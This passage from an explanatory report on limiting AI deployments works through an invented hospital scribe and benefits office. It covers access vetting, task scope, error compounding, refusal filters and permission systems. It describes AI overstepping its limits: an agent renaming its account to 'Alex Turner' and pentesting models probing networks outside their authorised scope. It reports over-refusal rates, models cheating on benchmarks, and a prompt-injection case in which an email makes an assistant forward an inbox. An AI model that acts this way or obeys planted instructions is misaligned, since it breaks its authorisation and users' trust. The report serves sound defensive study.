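|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced every seven days | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks and writing exploits | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | 75 |
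| Specialized Access | Organisations | Mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also single sign-on (one login for all systems) and devices with managed malware protection | 25 |

Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, while organisations supply their registration details. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and prohibit long-lived API keys.

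Some of this security depends on customers telling the truth, because applicants "attest" that they have the controls. Anthropic's software can check how long an API key lasts and keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements, but it can't check in the same way whether a firm looked into an employee's background. Anthropic keeps some oversight after approval, since most customers in the programme must let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

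The invented hospital's security team could apply for Defense Access to test the hospital's own systems. Anthropic advises customers to give each team only the tier it needs and everyone else no access, which follows the principle of least privilege. Whether the hospital could do this would depend on its subscription. On an Enterprise plan, an administrator assigns access by role, but on the smaller Team plan, every user gets access, including clinicians who never do security work.

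*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. OpenAI accepts individuals aged 18 or over for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red, for more advanced security testing, is open only to approved organisations. Signing a contract or buying a subscription doesn't guarantee access to either tier. After OpenAI approves a company, reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects (OpenAI, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*).

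OpenAI placed tighter restrictions on its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it launched on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that it was at first available only to a small number of approved customers, because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands. Organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval to use the model. They must also enforce single sign-on and, by default, can connect through the API only from approved network addresses.

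Biology has similar programmes, with more emphasis on institutions. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets professionals use Mythos 5.1 for research and development that Fable blocks. Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants, in partnership with the US government, when it announced the model. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks an organisation to show that its research fits its institutional mission. The organisation must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who oversees access. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access, a deadline that is useful only if someone at the organisation is monitoring the logs.

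Access can widen as a developer gains experience. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to selected enterprise customers. These customers had to work on improving human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In September, OpenAI made the model available to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Customers still have to pass the vetting.

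The available figures on admissions are rough. OpenAI was expanding its cybersecurity programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that secure critical software early access to Mythos, grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, as Netzwoche's *Anthropic öffnet Mythos für 150 weitere Organisationen* (2026) reported. These figures show that vetting can work for more than a handful of customers, but they don't cover rejected applicants or any later misuse of the models by those admitted.

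### Mistakes, shared accounts and suppliers

Access control does nothing about honest mistakes. All 3,130 of the faulty drafts the hospital gets each month could come from trained clinicians who requested notes for their own patients. Access control can support other safeguards, for instance by limiting the scribe to staff who have taken the course, but the benefit depends on whether the course makes staff better at noticing errors.

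Shared accounts weaken access controls even against misuse. On a busy ward with two computers, staff may leave one doctor logged in all day because logging in again takes too long. The log then attributes everyone's requests to that doctor, and the software checks the wrong person's patient list. If the developer blocks the doctor's identifier, everyone who relied on the login loses access to the scribe. A disciplinary rule against sharing might help a little, but a badge that logs a clinician in within a second or two would probably help more, because it removes the reason to share.

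Limits on the number of users may create the same temptation. A security firm with 90 testers can have only 75 users with Red Team Access, and Anthropic counts every Claude Console administrator toward that limit. If the firm exceeds the limit in the Console, all its workspaces lose access until it has 75 users or fewer. The limit reduces the number of people who can use a dangerous capability, but it also gives testers without access a reason to borrow a colleague's login.

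Suppliers are harder to control because the hospital doesn't employ their staff. An engineer at the company that sells the scribe may need to see transcripts to repair a fault, and a general support account might let them see transcripts at every hospital the company serves. The hospital's personnel office won't know when that engineer resigns. The hospital can ask the supplier to use named accounts, request access for each repair and let that access expire afterwards. It still has to trust the supplier's controls, and a criminal who takes over a supplier's account may look like an engineer doing routine maintenance.

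### Shutting out legitimate users

Vetting also disadvantages honest people who fail it or never apply. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many cybersecurity defenders were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects, but OpenAI offers the programme only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

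Large institutions have an advantage in such a system. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, can support an application to Anthropic for Red Team Access with a recognised security certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report or a paid scheme for reporting flaws that has run for a year. Big companies often have these already. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security and evidence of recent work. A tester who works alone can't get access, however skilled. There is good reason for these rules, since a fake company is easier to invent than a long public record, but a new firm may have to compete for a year without a tool its established rivals can use.

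The developers reply that they want to help smaller defenders too. Anthropic aims to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can", according to its *Cyber Verification Program* page from October, and independent researchers can apply for the lowest tier on an ordinary paid plan. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly while access grows with trust. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services.

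Subsidies help organisations that can't afford the model, but they do less for those that can't pass the vetting. A small clinic might get a discount and still have nobody to set up phishing-resistant logins. It may be better to give such organisations the results of the model's work than access to it. In October, Anthropic (2026) began to offer free security scans to open-source projects. The volunteers who maintain a project learn about its flaws without access to a model that can write exploits. Similarly, the Cyber Verification Program lets an approved firm use Claude for a client who receives only the finished work.

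If blocking were more precise, fewer people would need vetting. Anthropic reports that its newer biology safeguards interrupt harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than those launched with Fable 5. This matters to hospitals, because a doctor who asks an ordinary question about an infection shouldn't have to prove that they aren't making a weapon. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the starting rate, however, so readers can't calculate how many harmless requests are still interrupted. If the old safeguards interrupted 20 in every 1,000, the new ones would interrupt 3.

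Staff who are refused access or have to wait for it can turn to unapproved tools, a practice often called shadow AI. Suppose a hospital has 300 clinicians and its scribe course takes 25 people a month. The last group waits a year while colleagues finish their notes early, and everyone waiting has a phone that can open a free chatbot. If 30 of them each paste five consultations a week into a private account, about 650 consultations a month leave the hospital's control. The hospital can't restrict what these clinicians ask for by role, log their requests, or close their accounts when they leave. Its quality team may not know that AI wrote the notes.

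The hospital could block chatbot websites on its own network, but staff could still open them on a personal phone with a mobile connection. It could also run the course weekly, which would cut the longest wait from a year to about three months, or put the essential part online so that new doctors can finish it on their first day. A shorter course might teach less, but the hospital would need to weigh that against the fact that untrained staff are already writing notes with untested tools. It could start with an anonymous survey asking clinicians which tools they use and why.

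## How narrow should the task be?

A trained clinician with a valid login can still ask the scribe to do something nobody has tested. For example, a doctor seeing a child on her own list might ask it to add the right dose for the child's weight. Access controls would not block her. A task scope would rule out the request if the hospital had written the scope precisely enough for staff and software to apply.

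### Writing the scope down

A written scope states the system's purpose, what may go into it, what may come out, which cases it excludes and what happens to a request outside it. The invented hospital's scope might look like this:

| Part | Scope of the scribe |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Draft a visit note for the clinician who saw the patient to correct and sign |
| Permitted inputs | The transcript of one outpatient visit, in English, with a patient aged 18 or over; whether the visit was in person or by telephone |
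| Permitted outputs | One draft under fixed headings: reason for visit, history, examination, medication, and the plan the clinician stated |
| Excluded cases | Children; visits through an interpreter; emergency and inpatient care; any diagnosis, dose or test the clinician did not mention; letters and billing codes |
| Requests outside the scope | The software gives the reason, opens a blank note for the clinician to fill in, and logs the request |

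It is easy to forget the last row. If the software simply refuses, doctors have another reason to turn to shadow AI.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote similar profiles for 21 single-purpose assistants to test language models in *OffTopicEval*. Each profile gave the assistant's role, what it could and could not do, a standard reply for everything else, and examples of good answers and good refusals. Examples would help the hospital's staff too. For instance, a doctor's instruction to a patient not to double her tablets belongs in the note, but a doctor who wants to know whether the patient could safely double them has to look elsewhere.

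Ordinary software can enforce part of this scope. The appointment system already holds the patient's age, the clinic and any booking for an interpreter, so the hospital can disable the scribe for visits that don't qualify. Stopping the model from adding a dose that nobody mentioned is harder, because someone has to compare the draft with the transcript to notice the addition. The hospital should therefore define as much of the scope as it can using facts it already records.

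### Testing and spotting mistakes

With a narrow scope, the hospital can test the scribe on the kind of visits the scribe will handle. Suppose the hospital wants 200 test visits for each kind of use. If it uses the scribe only for adult outpatient visits in English, it needs 200. If it adds children, inpatients and two more languages, there are twelve combinations and it needs 2,400. It would probably struggle to find 200 inpatient children who speak the least common language, so it would approve that use on very little evidence.

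The tests should include requests the system ought to turn down. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a set of prompts that deliberately test the boundary, such as requests for a diagnosis, each with an expected refusal, redirection or permitted alternative. Testers have to keep adding to the set because a fixed one becomes outdated as the model and its users change.

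Mistakes are also easier to spot in a narrow task. A clinician who didn't examine the patient can see at once that the "examination" heading should be empty. In a long agent run, a reviewer has to work out which of many steps went wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models could do this. On the longest quarter of the runs, their accuracy at finding the first error fell by about 11 to 22 percentage points, while their accuracy at judging individual steps fell by about 4 to 13. These results may not carry over to people, but a tired caseworker reading a hundred steps would plausibly have the same trouble.

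### How errors add up

A longer task also gives a system more chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps fail independently of each other, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. At 99% reliability per step:

| Steps | Probability that every step succeeds | Cases with at least one failed step, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
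| 1 | 99% | 100 |
| 20 | 82% | 1,821 |
| 100 | 37% | 6,340 |

To get a 100-step task entirely right 99% of the time, the system could fail at only about one step in 10,000.

Real steps are rarely independent, so the formula can be too pessimistic. Failures that cluster in a few hard cases do less damage overall than failures spread evenly. Suppose 1% of the applications to a benefits office are illegible scans on which every step fails, and no step fails on the rest. Each step is still 99% reliable, but 99% of applications get through all 100 steps without an error.

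The formula can also be too optimistic, because each step may be less reliable in a long run than when tested on its own. Models tend to become less reliable as their input gets longer. Early mistakes also stay in the agent's notes, and later steps build on them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out that the results can be consistent with each other and still wrong. If an agent misreads a claimant's income at step 3, the next 97 steps may all be consistent with the wrong entitlement, and a reviewer who only checks that the figures match will approve it.

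A system that can correct itself does much better. If it repairs 80% of its failures, a 1% failure rate per step drops to 0.2%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 82%. However, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, found that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside information, and can make it worse. In one comparison, the strongest model got 94% of answers right at first but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%. Correction is more promising when the system can compare its work with something external, such as a payroll record or a test result. It also has to happen before the mistake takes effect, since an agent can't take back a refusal letter that the claimant has already read.

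Agents often have the information they need and don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically appeared about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contained only failures, so these figures don't show how often agents recover. A language model annotated the runs, though Wang and colleagues compared its results with human labels for most of them.

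They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. A scope that prohibited changes to user accounts would have ruled out the renaming. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a task statement fixed at the start was one of the controls that could have caught many of the failures. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the others, the fault often lay in a plan that the agent would have followed again.

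### A million steps without an error

Breaking a long task into very small parts can make it reliable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone with an error rate of one in a thousand moves would make about a thousand wrong moves.

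Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model received only the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often a sign of confused reasoning. It kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It finished the puzzle without an error.

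If each vote is right with probability *p*, and the right answer competes with only one wrong answer, the probability that the right answer wins by a lead of *k* votes is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)*ᵏ*)

With *p* at 99.9% and a lead of three, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion steps, which gives about a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. With *p* at 99%, the chance is only about 34%, but a lead of four raises it to about 99%. These figures assume that errors are independent. In a trial with 10,000 random positions, two runs of the model never made an error on the same position. Even so, one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting.

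The invented hospital could not copy this method unchanged. The researchers supplied the strategy in advance, and every move had one correct answer that software could compare exactly, whereas ten models might word the same patient history in ten different ways. Voting also can't remove an error that all the voters share. If the microphone turns "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty", every model call reads "fifty" and the vote is unanimous. Splitting the task can also introduce errors. If one call writes the history and another the plan, the input to the second may leave out the allergy that the patient mentioned at the start. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some important problems may not break down into such small steps.

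Current models can also complete long tasks without such strict division. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. In February 2026, the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate and about one hour at 80%. If failures came at a steady rate, the 80% figure would be over four and a half hours. The much lower estimate suggests that some short tasks are hard for the model, so a short task isn't necessarily safe.

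These estimates are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calculated that correcting for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people might reduce the leading models' 50% figures by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Newer models are also hard to measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on whether runs in which the model cheated counted as failures or successes. Models can clearly complete some long tasks, but a benefits office needs a success rate far above 80%, and these estimates don't show how long a task can be if the model must succeed 99% of the time.

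### Telling a model to stay on its task

The cheapest way to enforce a scope is to describe it in the model's instructions. Lei and colleagues tested how well this works. They gave each of their 21 assistants 50 questions that it should answer, and 3,351 factual questions from unrelated fields that it should refuse. Another model then rewrote the unrelated questions to look as if they belonged to the assistant's job. An algebra problem, for instance, might become a question about scheduling medical appointments. These are some of the results in English:

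| Model | Accepted questions on its task | Refused plain off-task questions | Refused disguised off-task questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

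The developers have since released newer models, so the individual scores are out of date. The spread is still useful because models that did almost equally well on their own task differed enormously in what they refused. A hospital that tested only ordinary visits would miss these differences. Its doctors aren't trying to trick the scribe, but an honest request can resemble a disguised one. For example, "Finish the note and work out her new dose" looks like note-writing but also asks for a medical recommendation.

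Once a model had accepted one disguised question, it often accepted more. Llama 3.3, acting as a personnel assistant, at first refused 69% of disguised questions, but only 3% after it had accepted one. This is a good reason to start a new session for every note.

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after the user's question, telling the model to focus on its original instructions. Llama then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of proper ones. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 57% of proper questions, down from 97%. In the hospital, such a drop would mean wrongly refusing thousands of clinicians' requests, so a change in wording needs the same tests as a new model.

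*Steering to Say No* (2026) found that instructions worked even less well on models that answer questions about images, which almost never refused in some tests. Changing the model's internal activity usually worked better, but customers using a model through a developer's API generally can't do that.

Agents can exceed their scope through their actions as well as their answers. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives agents security exercises, first without limits and then with a stated scope. Another model reviews the full record of each run, because checking only whether the agent succeeded would miss violations in failed attempts.

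### Filters, menus and approved answers

A hospital can also put a classifier in front of the model to block out-of-scope requests. A stricter threshold stops more of them but also blocks more legitimate requests. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that catches 78.6% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of safe ones. The next best model caught 66.1%. A filter for out-of-scope requests might do better or worse, but the same trade-off applies. If 200 of the hospital's 10,000 monthly requests were out of scope, a filter that matched this classifier would stop about 157 of them and miss 43, and it could also block up to 490 legitimate requests. With that many legitimate requests blocked, clinicians would soon treat a blocked request as a malfunction.

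Filters can also be slow. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured delays of up to 3.7 seconds for some accurate classifiers and less than a tenth of a second for lighter, less accurate ones. A large model that reasoned about each request took almost eight seconds. A delay that long might be tolerable once per note, but not at each of an agent's hundred steps.

The designers also have to decide what happens after the filter blocks something. In 26 of 58 runs in one collection that Wang and colleagues scanned, a model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. In a benefits office, such an answer could end up in a claimant's file.

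OpenAI recommends fixed menus and approved text. Fixed menus remove the need to interpret every possible request, and a menu of real drug names would prevent the scribe from inventing a drug. The scribe couldn't work from approved text alone, because every consultation is different, but it could attach a standard leaflet about a drug instead of writing new advice.

It would not prevent the scribe from choosing the wrong drug. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 50 flowcharts for repairing industrial equipment. In half of the 1,676 conversations, the simulated worker sometimes said something that the flowchart didn't cover. The models had been told to abstain when nothing matched, so they should have pointed this out, asked for clarification or passed the problem on. They invented a step in only 2.2% to 8.6% of these cases, but chose a real step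 that didn't fit the situation in 15.7% to 67.4%.

A real but irrelevant step can be harder to notice than an invented one. A pharmacist would query a drug that doesn't exist, but might not query a common drug at a common dose. The menu should therefore include "none of these", and the hospital should test how often the model picks that option when it should.

Llama 3.3 was the best of the ten models at recognising when the flowchart didn't apply, and handled 81.3% of those cases correctly. In Lei and colleagues' tests, the same model refused just 4% of disguised questions. So doing well on someone else's test of scope is a poor guide to how a model will behave in the hospital. I expect the most dependable limits are those that don't rely on the model, such as the age check in the appointment system.

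### The EU's exemption for narrow tasks

Under the EU AI Act, a narrow task can free a system from the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) allows this for a system in one of the Annex III areas if it does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
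- prepares for an assessment

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health or their performance at work.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "narrow procedural task" strictly. Software that turns visa documents into text, sorts them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could qualify for the exemption. It would lose the exemption if it labelled documents as useful or less useful, ranked them by merit, hid any of them or suggested what the official should do next. Software that sorts university applications by level of study could likewise be exempt, but not if it sorts them by the applicants' suitability.

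Preparatory work has similar limits. Giving an official the relevant legal provisions counts as preparation, but recommending an outcome in a particular case does not, even if a person checks the output. The Commission counts human involvement only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement on finished work.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and the authorities supervise that decision. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) explains that the provider must document its assessment and enter the system in a public database. That should make doubtful claims easier for outsiders to find than they were when US agencies reclassified their tools. If a provider's sales material promotes a general assistant for high-risk work, the European Commission would treat the system as intended for that work, even if the terms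 of service exclude it.

The Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 6(3) means.

### When a narrow step decides the outcome

A step can be narrowly defined and still determine what happens to someone. The Commission suggests that software which flags incomplete forms, so that an office can return them, could be exempt. If the software wrongly flags a complete claim for housing benefit, the office could return it and the claimant could miss the deadline and lose a month's money, without anyone having judged whether they were entitled to it. Converting a scanned payslip into figures is equally procedural, but a missing decimal point could turn €1,200.00 into €120,000.

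The Commission replies that Article 6(3) does not protect systems that materially influence decisions. It reads the exemptions narrowly and assesses connected systems as a whole, so a company can't split an eligibility assessment into five "procedural" modules and claim an exemption for each. One practical argument for the exemption is that almost any office software can affect an outcome if it fails. If that were enough to make software high-risk, a benefits office would need the full set of safeguards for its scanner.

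This is a good answer to companies that divide a system up to avoid the law, but it is less convincing on ordinary mistakes, because the classification depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do. A payslip reader that misreads one figure in ten has the same purpose as one that misreads one in ten thousand. The exemption may still be sensible policy, but a benefits office shouldn't take it as evidence that the software is accurate.

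Anthropic draws a similar line in its usage policy. Its requirements for high-risk recommendations don't apply when a customer uses Claude to carry out a decision that a person has already made, or to apply a fixed rule without any judgement about the individual. They also don't apply to general information, or to helping someone understand a diagnosis or decision that a qualified person has already given them.

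A fixed rule may need more judgement than it appears to. To apply "Approve if monthly income is below €2,000", for example, someone has to decide whether a one-off payment counts as monthly income. If Claude decides that, it is exercising judgement about the claimant, and the exemption arguably no longer applies.

Anthropic's exclusion for internal summaries seems wider than the EU's exemptions, since it applies even if the caseworker relies heavily on the summary. Under the Commission's draft, a tool that shapes how an official examines an individual claim could well be high-risk. A benefits office in the EU might therefore not have to meet Anthropic's review requirement but, from December 2027, still have to comply with Article 26 for the same summary.

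### How use widens over time

A scope that fits when the hospital approves it may no longer fit a year later. Suppose the scribe only drafts notes in January. In April a department adds billing codes to save time. In July the supplier's update adds a list of "possible next steps", and by October some doctors are ordering tests from it. The hospital now uses AI for medical recommendations, though nobody decided that it should. If the scribe runs on Claude, those suggestions fall under the review requirement, which didn't apply to drafting notes.

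With agents, the same thing can happen in a single session. *Beyond Automation* (2026) observed people using language models for authorised attempts to break into computer networks. One participant told a model to test two parts of a network. The model found a third and tested it too, without requesting approval. Another model proposed an out-of-scope network as a possible target, and the participant selected it. The model treated the selection as permission and continued, even after identifying the network as outside the original scope. Selecting an option suggested by a model should not be enough to change what an organisation has authorised.

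To catch gradual widening of the tool's use, the hospital can make one person responsible for the written scope, date each version, and require new tests before anyone adds a task. Every few months, that person can compare a sample of logged requests with the scope and check the supplier's update notes for new features. Widening is much harder to catch with a general chat tool, such as those in US veterans' hospitals, because almost any request can look like normal use.

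The hospital can use the log of refused requests to decide when to widen the scope. If 400 of the 10,000 monthly requests concern children, the paediatricians clearly want the scribe, and some may already be using something else. The hospital could test the scribe separately on children's visits, checking weights and doses especially carefully, and add those visits to the scope if the results are good enough. If not, it should tell the paediatricians why, and perhaps give them more time to write their notes.

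## What should the system be able to reach and change?

The AI scribe can do anything its permissions allow, even if its written scope is narrower. If its software can open every patient's record and send email, the model may do either by mistake. The hospital therefore needs to apply least privilege to the scribe as well as to the doctors who use it.

Permissions matter most for agents, which act by making tool calls. A tool call is a request from the model to other software, such as "search the records" or "send this message to this address". *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to these calls because an agent affects the outside world only through them.

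In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies in the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). A summary by the US National Security Agency puts privilege first among five areas of risk, according to TechInformed. In the guidance, as TinyFish quotes it, the agencies tell organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

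### What one visit note requires

Suppose a doctor finishes a consultation and presses "draft note". The hospital's software creates a credential, a code that works like a password, for that visit only. The scribe uses it to fetch the recording and write a draft, and after 15 minutes the credential expires. The scribe's permissions might look like this:

| Resource | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
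| Recording and transcript of this visit | Read, for 15 minutes | They contain what the note has to report |
| Draft field for this visit | Write, for 15 minutes | The doctor can correct or discard the draft |
| Signed notes | None | The doctor has already approved them |
| Other patients' records | None | Nothing in them belongs in this note |
| Prescribing system | None | Only the doctor prescribes |
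| Outgoing email and the web | None | The note stays inside the hospital |

The scribe doesn't need to open even this patient's record. Fox and colleagues found that scribes that had no patient record sometimes invented identities and dates, but ordinary software can copy the patient's name and the date from the appointment once the model has finished.

Permissions have to make sense in combination. Although reading a record doesn't change it, a system that can read every record and also send email can leak them all. Without the email permission, it could still show a doctor the wrong patient's results, but it couldn't send them to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, emailing a summary to a specialist is routine, unless an earlier step put another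 patient's test results into the summary.

Write access is more dangerous when nobody can undo the result, as with a letter the patient has already read. The hospital can make some actions reversible by delaying them, such as by holding letters for an hour or keeping deleted files for a month, but an urgent referral shouldn't wait.

Expiry matters for the scribe's credential as well as for staff accounts. Someone who stole a 15-minute credential could read only one transcript, while a standing credential for the whole archive would expose 120,000 visits after a year. However, temporary credentials need a service to issue 10,000 of them a month, and the scribe can't produce drafts when that service fails.

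### When the system takes text for an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack that uses text to make a model follow instructions it shouldn't. The user may type the instructions (direct injection), or someone may hide them in material the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection). Instructions and reading material both reach the model as text, so it can mistake one for the other.

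Shi and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to summarise its owner's recent emails. One email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The assistant forwards it, then finishes the summary, so the owner may not notice that anything went wrong. In a hospital, the instruction might be in a referral letter from outside, or someone might say it aloud during the recorded consultation.

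Attacks succeed much less often against newer models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of attacks on five models without extra defences. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into the zero, because attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model in a large trial.

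Permissions limit the damage when an attack succeeds. If a sentence in the recording causes the scribe to write a bad draft, the scribe still cannot email the draft, change a prescription or open another record. But the doctor might sign a note with a false sentence in it.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested permissions on the assumption that the attacker fully controls the model. It inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run instead of trying to fool the model. Across 609 pairings of a task with an attack, 18 attacks (about 3%) got through. Four succeeded because the policy had no rule for a particular combination of actions.

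### Enforcing permissions outside the model

Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, sits between an agent and its tools and checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and the details the agent may give it, such as "write to the draft field, for this visit only". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Ordinary software does the checking, so a persuasive email can't change the result.

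Someone still has to write the rules, and an agent's needs can change as it works. Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and propose changes along the way. A separate program then works out whether each change would allow anything new. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current rules allow and *A*(*P′*) is the set under the proposed rules, the change takes effect automatically only when

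*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't. Any other change needs approval. Only 6% of changes did in Shi and colleagues' tests, so a person could plausibly look at each one.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. In that test, every request for new permissions was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the requests, no attack succeeded. But Progent does not stop attacks that only alter what the agent writes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, which people often fail to write.

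Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, divides the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request but no outside material, and writes a short program listing every step. The reader receives the outside material but has no tools. For a visit note, the program would fetch the transcript, have the reader draft the note and put the result in the draft field. If the transcript contained an instruction to email the note to someone, the reader might write a strange draft, but the program would have no email step and the reader couldn't add one. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL also labels the reader's answers so it can enforce rules on where information may go.

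Peters-Gill and colleagues found a weakness in this design when several agents work together. Material that one agent takes in from outside can reach the next agent as part of its instructions, even if CaMeL protects each agent separately. Their successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

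In a separate test on 112 professional tasks, however, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by about another three points on average.

The price can be far higher when an agent has to change its plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, observed that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this, so a defence can score well there by holding the agent to its first plan. They wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to respond to what it finds, such as a checkout page that asks it to log in first. The results for two of their models were:

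| Defence | Model | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 6.7% |
| Progent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6%, 1.6% | 51.7%, 25.0% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o | 37.8%, 0% | 53.3%, 0% |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6%, 0% | 51.7%, 0% |

CaMeL's agents didn't finish a single task, so its perfect security is worth little here. Progent's rules blocked a growing number of useful tools as the tasks went on. Li and colleagues chose older models because newer ones were probably trained on the common attacks. Stronger models might perform better under the restrictions.

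These losses should matter less to the hospital than to a company with a general-purpose assistant. A scribe follows the same steps for every note, so it rarely needs a new plan. Even agents that operate a computer through its screen can often plan ahead, according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), although they do worse when the request doesn't describe the starting situation. An agent that handled a benefits claim from start to finish would be harder to restrict this way, because each document might require a different next step.

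### Approval prompts

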